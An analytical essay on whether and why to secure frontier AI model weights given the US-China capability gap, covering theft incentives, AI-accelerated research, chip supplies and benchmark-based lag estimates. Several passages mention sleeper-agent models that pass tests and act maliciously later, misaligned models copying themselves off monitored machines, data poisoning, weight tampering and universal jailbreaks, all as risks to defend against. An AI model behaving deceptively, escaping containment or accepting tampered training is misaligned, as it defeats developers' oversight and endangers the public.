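If the gap is 18 months, a thief can get most of the benefit from a model already on sale, but at three months only an internal model is worth stealing. As the gap closes, the gain from stealing that internal model also falls, from 19 months to four. Covino and Delaney are right about which weights to guard most closely, but a closing gap makes internal models more attractive only relative to released ones.

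The four-month unreleased lead is an assumption that outsiders have little evidence to check, but there are signs that the real lead is substantial. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump, but that adding its internal models shows a clear acceleration.

IAPS also describes a "take and transfer" strategy, in which Chinese developers would steal an internal model and distill it into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek had already distilled its own R1 this way. The developers would avoid the cost of training a frontier model and would need far fewer chips to serve customers, which would get around American export controls. They could also sell the smaller models without publishing the stolen weights. But the commercial benefit would last only until someone else released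 equally good models.

The same essay warns of sabotage. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and maliciously later, and China could try to plant similar behavior in models meant for American infrastructure or defense. The formula doesn't capture this danger, because an attacker who can tamper with a model that helps run a power grid benefits even if the two countries' models are equally good.

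Covino and Delaney feared that Chinese hackers might learn more about internal models than American leaders knew. Since then, a June 2026 executive order has created a voluntary scheme that lets agencies test powerful models for up to 30 days before developers share them with trusted partners, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. The scheme could still miss the internal models that worried Covino and Delaney, because a company has no date for sharing a model it keeps for its own research.

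### Greenblatt's expectation that China will steal the key models

Ryan Greenblatt is more pessimistic about security. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025), he forecast that China would steal the key models. He also expected the United States to steal a Chinese company's weights if that company took the lead and kept them private.

Greenblatt distinguished three stages of capability and guessed how well companies would protect their models at each:

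| Stage | Security he expects | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research labor tenfold | Quite weak, perhaps SL3 or lower | Easy to steal, though states may not yet make it a top priority |
| AI that outperforms top human experts | Somewhat better, perhaps SL4 or lower | Probably stolen, as states better understand its value |
| Very superhuman AI | Good enough, partly because AI has helped improve it | Probably not stolen, despite what could be an unprecedented effort |

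The formula measures what a successful theft would gain, while Greenblatt's argument depends on how likely a theft is to succeed. Suppose China's own best model would be 20 months behind the best American internal model, while a stolen copy would put China only one month behind. With a 90 percent chance of theft, China's expected lag is 2.9 months. If Chinese labs then halve their own lag to 10 months, the expected lag falls only to 1.9 months. With a 10 percent chance of theft, the same improvement cuts the expected lag from 18.1 months to 9.1.

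People who expect theft to succeed therefore have little reason to change their forecasts because of DeepSeek, but those who think American security will hold should change theirs a lot.

Greenblatt concedes that a stronger Chinese industry makes security less appealing and, especially, less politically viable. A narrower American lead reduces the gain from stealing a model, but Chinese labs would partly offset this by adapting stolen models faster. If the public gap shrinks from 18 months to 8 while the time needed to use a stolen model falls from 6 months to 1, the gain from theft drops from 14 months to 9, rather than to 4 without the faster adaptation.

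Greenblatt thinks that if both countries have the same models, computing power matters more than how quickly each country adapts them or how well it uses them, because the models can help with both. Export controls would then have to cover chips for running finished models (inference) as well as chips for training them.

One reader asked what would happen in a war between two countries with the same superintelligence if one had ten times the computing power and the other had five times the drones. Greenblatt's analysis is limited here because computing power may determine who improves AI fastest without determining who wins a war that starts before those improvements reach the battlefield.

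He expected weak security, and the December reports on OpenAI and Anthropic suggest he has been right so far. He also expected theft, which is harder to check because the most capable spies may leave no public trace.

Greenblatt thinks small security improvements still matter, but he places most of his hope in protecting the last stage. His argument gives companies a strong reason to prepare for that stage and the government a strong reason to control chips. It gives much less reason to expect security to preserve an American lead before then.

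### Why some months could matter more than others

The formula gives every month the same value. That could be badly wrong in the kind of intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner predicted, because each month would bring more progress than the last.

If American labs were improving their models at twice the ordinary pace, a theft that gained China four months would give it eight months of ordinary progress. At almost five times the ordinary pace, the same theft would give it as much as 19 months of ordinary progress. A lead of only a few months could then separate models with very different abilities.

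Faster progress makes security more valuable, but it can also increase the progress lost to security measures. In the earlier calculation, slowing research by 10 percent for a year was worthwhile against a theft that would gain the thief four months only if it lowered the chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points. If progress is twice as fast throughout the year, the progress lost to the slowdown and the progress gained by the thief both double, so the threshold remains 30 points.

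The threshold falls to 15 points if the company does its security work while progress is at its ordinary pace and the theft would happen after that pace has doubled. Compounding therefore strengthens the case for starting early on slow, expensive work, such as changing buildings and hardware. It is a weaker argument for restrictions that would keep slowing researchers after progress sped up. IFP's proposal to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them fits this reasoning better than imposing the strictest rules immediately.

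Rapid progress also makes a stolen model obsolete sooner. If American labs are moving at twice the ordinary pace, a thief who takes a month to get the model running is already behind by what would ordinarily be two months of progress.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Here "led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

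Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

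Claude rated its own contribution, which is one reason for caution. More importantly, the share of work an AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the company is moving. If people still have to wait for experiments to finish, automating a quarter of the work might save little time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

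The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark measure gives 1.9, but the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and adding models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

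Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that a model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of training methods. If AI speeds up only the discovery of methods, the pace of discovery must more than double for overall progress to double. If methods normally account for half of all progress, for example, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

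She then assumes that research labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, which gives a simple relationship:

**Pace of discovering new methods is proportional to √(research labor × computing power for experiments)**

With computing power unchanged, doubling the pace requires four times as much research labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra raises her estimate for today to about ten, meaning that AI lets each researcher do ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees informally report a figure of about 12.

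If Cotra is right, Anthropic has already reached the first of Greenblatt's three stages, with about the level of security he predicted. The acceleration seems to have surprised Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the later stages also arrive early, companies will have less time to build the defenses he is counting on. Even the SL5 Task Force's target date is 2028 or 2029.

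Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. When one of its Gemini 4 models scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organizational investment.

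A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) summarizes his comments to the Financial Times. He called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a significant factor in the lab's stronger position and linked it to faster model releases. Both accounts could be true if AI helps Google finish models sooner but has not yet changed the long-term growth of its index. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated because it rests on measurements.

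The case for protecting a short lead depends on the pace of progress continuing to rise, not just doubling once, so that those who are ahead get much further ahead. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Compounding progress is now plausible enough to plan for, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one company and covers about a year.

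### What a thief short of chips could do

Whoever steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Running a few copies might be enough to find flaws in foreign software. Replacing a large research staff would take many more copies, plus chips to test their ideas.

Researchers compare stocks of AI chips by converting them into Nvidia H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's 2026 supply at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented from Western companies. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese AI users appear to need, came to 2.8 million. The writers did not share results until both had finished, though the second acknowledged having to guess much more.

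American companies have far more AI computing power than China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's total. That would be about 14 million, or roughly five times China's estimated supply in 2026.

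Smuggling helps China but probably can't close the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI doubts that smugglers could bring in the millions of chips needed to come close to matching the largest American companies.

The national total may understate what China could do in an emergency, because one project needs only some of the chips. If Beijing gave a quarter of ChinaTalk's 2.7 million H100-equivalents to a single project, that project would have about 680,000. The Chinese business site DoNews, in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026), puts Anthropic's Mythos model at 10 trillion weights. If that is right and each weight takes one byte, a copy would need at least 125 H100s to fit in memory. The project could run more than 5,000 copies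 at once if it used all its chips to run them, and each copy could work on many tasks.

That would be ample for hacking, weapons research or producing data to train smaller models. It would help much less in a race to improve AI, because the project would have only about 40 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. If AI did nearly all the research and both sides divided their chips the same way, Cotra's relationship implies that the Chinese project would discover new methods at about 40 percent of OpenAI's pace. Stealing the weights would therefore bring the two sides level only briefly.

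China's domestic AI chips are better suited to running a stolen model than to training a new one. DoNews reports that Chinese companies use these chips mainly for inference and only in a minor role for training the most advanced models. ByteDance, for example, planned to buy 50,000 domestic chips to answer users' questions in its Doubao assistant. Stealing a trained model would let China skip the stage where its own chips are weakest, so export controls that hamper training also make theft more tempting.

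On balance, the shortage of chips weakens the compounding argument more than the argument for guarding internal models. Compounding matters most when a country can run a large automated research program, while a stolen internal model can be useful on a modest number of chips. The last term of the formula, the time needed to put a stolen model to use, should therefore depend on what the model is used for. If the public gap is three months, a hacking unit that gets the model running in one month still gains four months. A national research program that takes more than five months to gather enough chips gains nothing, because Chinese labs would have an equally good model by then.

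## Which safety reasons for securing weights depend on an American lead

People who want weights secured for safety have several different aims. Secure weights could:

- keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, terrorists and small states, who could strip out the safeguards
- keep copies of a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, off computers that nobody monitors
- stop anyone from secretly altering a model that people rely on
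- give a cautious developer time to slow down
- make a pause or an international agreement workable, since nobody can pause a model that has leaked.

Only the time to slow down requires a lead. The table compares three situations, assuming that Chinese labs keep publishing their best models.

| Reason for securing weights | United States years ahead | Months ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting misuse | Strong | Strong, but only for months | Weak, except for unreleased models |
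| Containing a misaligned model | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Preventing tampering | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Time to slow down | Strong | Weak | None, unless rivals slow down too |
| A workable pause or agreement | Strong, but China may reject a deal that freezes the gap | Strong, with a smaller gap to argue over | Strong, if both countries stop publishing |

### Misuse and the best downloadable model

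Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that stolen weights would be dangerous even if America kept its lead. He compares them to nuclear weapons, which the United States works hard to keep from rogue states even though its own arsenal would still be far ahead of theirs. A terrorist group needs only a model good enough to help with one attack, even if American models are better.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, ties security to what a model can do, so its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do not depend on which country is ahead. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make such a weapon, the policy recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons of this kind, the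 policy recommends security of roughly SL4.

How long security can keep a capability from such groups depends on when someone publishes an equally good model. In the earlier example, an American company finishes a model four months before releasing it. If a Chinese lab publishes an equivalent 18 months after the American release, securing the weights can keep an unguarded version out of the hands of people who cannot train their own model for up to 22 months after the American model is finished. That maximum falls to 12 months if the Chinese model comes eight months after the American release, and to four if both are released on the same day.

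The obvious objection is that securing a model's weights achieves nothing if an equally strong model is public. RAND accepts this for published models, writing that there is no value in securing particular copies of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* extends the objection to any attempt to stop AI from spreading. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match frontier models within months, so controls would constantly erode.

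In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments can control AI chips as they control uranium. They want governments to track chips and developers to secure weights, so that terrorists can get neither. Chips limit what a small group can do with a large model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3. Most users will therefore access models of that size through cloud companies, which can check customers, keep logs and limit use. This hinders a terrorist cell much more than a small state.

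Even without controls on chips, the objection holds only for capabilities that downloadable models already have. Suppose an American model can find flaws in hospital software and design a new pathogen, while the best downloadable model can only find the flaws. Stealing the American model would add little to the danger of hacking but a great deal to the danger of a pandemic. Two models with similar average scores can differ like this, so a developer would have to compare them one capability at a time.

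It also doesn't matter which country made the downloadable model. Securing American models would do almost nothing to limit misuse if China were years ahead and published all its weights. But if the two countries were level and neither published its weights, a theft from either could give a criminal group a frontier model.

Security can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably not prevent it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner thinks a more realistic aim is to make good use of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. The delay achieves much less unless people use it to prepare. Software companies could fix flaws, and DNA suppliers could improve their screening of orders for known pathogens.

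Theft may not be the easiest way to get an unguarded model, either. When Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025, it explained that the weapons scenarios it was considering involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, was more likely than theft to cause this. But security matters more for internal models, because outsiders cannot jailbreak a model they cannot access.

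### Containing a model and keeping it unaltered

A misaligned model could escape without a thief's help. It may work with the developer's code and computers every day, and Thiergart argues that companies should treat such systems as a new type of insider threat. Aschenbrenner wants developers to build and test superintelligence on machines with no outside connection, to keep a model from copying itself to computers they cannot control.

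Preventing a model from escaping is a reason to secure its weights whether or not the United States leads, because an escaped model is just as unmonitored if it came from the second-best lab as from the best. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so China and the United States each benefit when the other's developers contain their models.

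Containment still matters even though anyone can already run a public model without monitoring, because a well-behaved public model does not make an escaped model that behaves badly any safer. Public models would make containment pointless only if they were equally capable and already had equally dangerous goals, which would be a much bigger problem than weight security.

An American lead does matter for a related danger. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes a state or company that steals a model capable of improving itself, runs it without adequate precautions and loses control of the result. This danger is greatest when the United States is far ahead, because a thief who is years behind could not have caused the disaster without the stolen model. Theft adds less risk when a rival has caught up, since that rival could already make the same mistake with its own model.

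Tampering is a separate problem from theft. IAPS's *AI Integrity* defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise how a system behaves. Banerjee, who works at IAPS, warns that perfect protection against copying would not guarantee integrity. An attacker could plant harmful examples in public data that a developer later uses for training, without entering the company's systems. Someone with access to the servers could also swap the real weights for a doctored set. A cap on outgoing data would stop neither attack. Banerjee recommends signed records of how a developer trained a model and regular checks that the weights in use match a reference copy.

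The harm from tampering depends on how much people rely on the model. IAPS reports that more than 60 percent of American federal employees use AI daily. They need an unaltered model whether China is behind or ahead. Users need this even when the weights are public. A hospital that runs Qwen has no reason to keep the weights secret, but it still has to know that the copy on its servers is the one it tested.

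### A lead as time to slow down

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe. American developers could spend an extra six months on alignment research or use their models to develop defenses against newly invented weapons, and officials would have more time to make decisions. With a lead of only one to two months, he expects a breakneck arms race with "no room at all to get safety right."

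Theft can shorten a lead to the time the thief needs to get the stolen copy running. If that takes a month, an 18-month lead loses 17 months that developers could have spent on safety, and a three-month lead loses two. If the United States and China are level, theft has no American lead to shorten.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much time they would allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, while a lead secured by the American government might provide one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. If company leaders give little support, a small safety team would have to work with limited computing power.

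*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would keep improving its models until they could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to take over the work, saving the rest because the models would also need time to proceed carefully once in charge. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even with this plan. A lead of a few months is useful, but much less so than the margin Aschenbrenner described.

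A national lead is also not enough to let a developer pause, because it has American competitors too. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Brundage wrote after the release of DeepSeek-R1 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. The United States could therefore be three years ahead of China without any American company being able to pause for long. To use the national lead, the companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

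Anthropic used to promise to meet its safety standards whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes why the company dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, since that would trigger burdensome measures or even a pause.

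Rivals with equally capable models can still slow down if they do it together. Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk, it will delay its own models until its precautions are at least as good. This kind of coordination requires rivals to trust each other a good deal or have a way to check each other's precautions.

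In one situation, poor security would let American companies slow down while losing little of their lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* points out that if China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows China. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage on its own. This works less well as Chinese labs get better at building models themselves.

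### Pauses and agreements

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, proposes making nearly all frontier AI research public, including code and algorithms, while guarding the weights against even the most capable states. It warns that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects and increase the risk of misuse. The group thinks neither would necessarily be fatal, but that weight security will probably be necessary once models match top human experts.

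The plan keeps weights secure without keeping the methods secret. Its very rough estimate is that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects. A project with the methods but not the weights would still have to train its own model, which takes many chips and is harder to hide than running a stolen copy.

Secure weights would also make an agreement easier to check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if weights could not leave a registered data center, inspectors would know where all use of the model took place. The paper rates this as medium in feasibility and estimates it would take one to five years. The security would have to stop insiders from removing a model for the country that operates the data center, whereas companies normally try to keep out foreign spies. That country might therefore have to let foreigners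 help design the security.

A leak could also make the notice period in an international agreement too long. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a limit on the computing power that members may use to train a model, and suggests that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. But a country that had stolen a member's best model could catch up without finishing a data center or training a model of its own, and four months could then be too long for members to wait.

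*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) identifies countries outside the agreement and covert projects within member countries as two of the main threats to it. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A stolen model would give a covert project a head start and make abandoning the agreement more tempting.

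None of this requires an American lead, but a lead affects what each side will accept. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead. He thinks that if the gap were larger and the leading country cared most about safety, the conditions for lifting the limits could track the real danger more accurately, even if they were harder to verify.

Friedman is more pessimistic in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment, while the concessions that would attract China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the two countries were more evenly matched, they would have less of a lead to argue over, but each might worry more that a little cheating would put the other ahead.

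Open-weight releases are a more basic obstacle, because even an agreement that stops labs from training new models cannot withdraw the ones people have already downloaded. Both countries would have to stop their labs from publishing the weights of models above whatever limit they agreed on.

### Whether level rivals have more reason to secure weights

If American and Chinese models are equally capable, the two countries gain less by stealing each other's weights, but each country still has weights that the other's enemies want. A terrorist group planning to attack an American city can use a stolen Chinese model just as well as a stolen American one.

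Suppose each country has one leading model, keeps it private and has a 20 percent chance of losing it to such a group. If the two risks are independent, the group has a 36 percent chance of getting at least one model. If the United States cuts its own risk to 5 percent and China does nothing, the chance falls only to 24 percent. If both cut their risk to 5 percent, it falls to about 10 percent. When their models are equally capable, each country has a strong reason to care about the other's security, but not necessarily a stronger reason to improve its own.

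Acting on that interest has a nuclear precedent. Brundage notes that the United States and Russia worked closely to lock up nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed, and that countries with better controls help others secure their stockpiles because almost nobody benefits from loose weapons. Some American policy proposals already combine protection with cooperation. An IFP report recommends that agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan and other members of a US-China dialogue explore whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups.

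Rivals might still hesitate to help each other reach the highest levels of security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from reckless AI projects by spying on them and threatening to sabotage them. A data center that could keep out every foreign intelligence service would be harder to watch or disrupt remotely, so rivals would mainly have to threaten physical attack. A shared safety agreement could reduce this conflict. Anthropic's policy suggests that developers bound by a credible agreement would not need to protect their weights from each other, and could concentrate on everyone else.

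Cooperation of this kind also requires China to have weights it wants to protect. Most of the frontier Chinese models that outsiders know about are completely open, according to multipliercg, so the two countries have little to protect together until Chinese labs start keeping their best models private.

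## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The calculations so far have used public gaps of 3, 8 and 18 months without settling which is realistic. Estimates made in 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, and they differ even for the same model. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks." Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. Much of this disagreement is about how to measure the lag.

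### How to compute a lag in months

A single benchmark, or standardized test, can't track AI progress for long, because it stops distinguishing good models once they all score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one overall score.

The index uses item response theory, a method from psychology for comparing students who sat different exams. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains the calculation, which estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with capability. The estimates are the values that best predict the models' actual scores. The units are arbitrary, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

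Kimi K3 shows how to turn points into months. Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, and it scored 157.3. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) on February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) on March 5, so American developers passed Kimi K3's level somewhere between those dates. There are three ways to choose the starting point:

- Counting from March 5, when an American model first did clearly better, gives 133 days, or 4.4 months.
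- Counting from February 5, when OpenAI released the last American record-holder that Kimi K3 beat, gives 161 days, or 5.3 months.
- Drawing a straight line through the American records puts the crossing at about February 10, which gives 5.1 months.

Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries uses the first method and treats models within one point of each other as equal. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and across that interval the first method gives a lag of 2.8 to 5.3 months.

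### The main estimates

Epoch AI measured the gap for every day since 2023 and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The data end around the start of 2026, so the average excludes the strongest Chinese releases.

Epoch AI found that from January through May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. This is roughly the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that also found a four-month lag.

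The four-month estimate depends on a rule that is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model had needed the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag. It is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, and the frontier, rising 14 points a year, takes about seven months to gain that much.

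The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arrived at a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each field counted equally. CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler form that gives each task a difficulty and nothing else:

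**Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))**

It then puts capability on a scale where every 400 additional points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the lag was about six months.

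*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lags. Raschka used the Progress Index, a long-run scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on December 3, so its lag had grown to 93 days.

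| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Best Chinese and best American, every day | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed, every day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
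| Epoch AI's scores, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raschka, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | 95 days (3.1 months) |
| Raschka, November and December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 64 days (2.1 months), then 93 (3.1 months) |

Only Raschka's estimate includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led his index in December. The Epoch AI scores used here date from September 1, before those two models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and CAISI's two assessments are even older.

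### The dispute over CAISI's tests

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI put it eight months behind. The six-month difference between the two estimates comes mostly from a few tests.

On three mathematics competitions V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, against 96 to 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On science questions it trailed by five or six points. It did far worse on these three:

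| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation shares this set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with only a few outsiders, so readers could object that nobody else can check whether the tests are fair. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has reasons to want American models to look good. An evaluator that chose its tests after seeing the scores could produce almost any lag it wanted.

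CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by result. Keeping a test private also prevents developers from training their models on its questions. To check that it was running V4 Pro properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public set of graduate-level science questions.

The secrecy of some tests can't explain the whole difference, because the largest of the three gaps is on the hacking test, which CAISI describes as public. There may also be a real gap in mathematics, but the tests were too easy to show it.

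Epoch AI's index is a better check because a separate organization calculates it from a different mix of tests. On that index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, and GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 to GPT-5.2's 153.3. Each Chinese model is slightly below the American model CAISI paired it with, so CAISI's private tests do not seem to have distorted its placements.

The eight-month figure describes V4 Pro well but is probably too long for China as a whole that spring. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, had a higher Epoch AI score, 151.0, and was only five months behind by the one-point rule. CAISI's trend lines also show an American lead of roughly eight months, but they include only the Chinese models CAISI had tested.

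### Why the same model can look weeks or months behind

The estimate of how far Kimi K3 trails American models depends more on the choice of benchmarks than on the statistics. The writer scaling01 estimated a lag of about 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare new releases, and about five months on preliminary ECI scores. Kimi K3 does best on short programming problems and on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and these two categories make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index.

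Kimi K3's performance is uneven, according to The Decoder. It took first place in a ranking of web page code based on people's preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, it scored about 39 percent, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90 percent. A joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

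Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. But 24 of the 35 tested agentic work or image understanding, and scaling01 says none was a serious mathematics test. A Chinese model may have caught up in programming while still trailing in mathematics.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more for public ones. If that evidence is right, estimates based on public tests understate the lag.

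Poor testing can also make a model look worse than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

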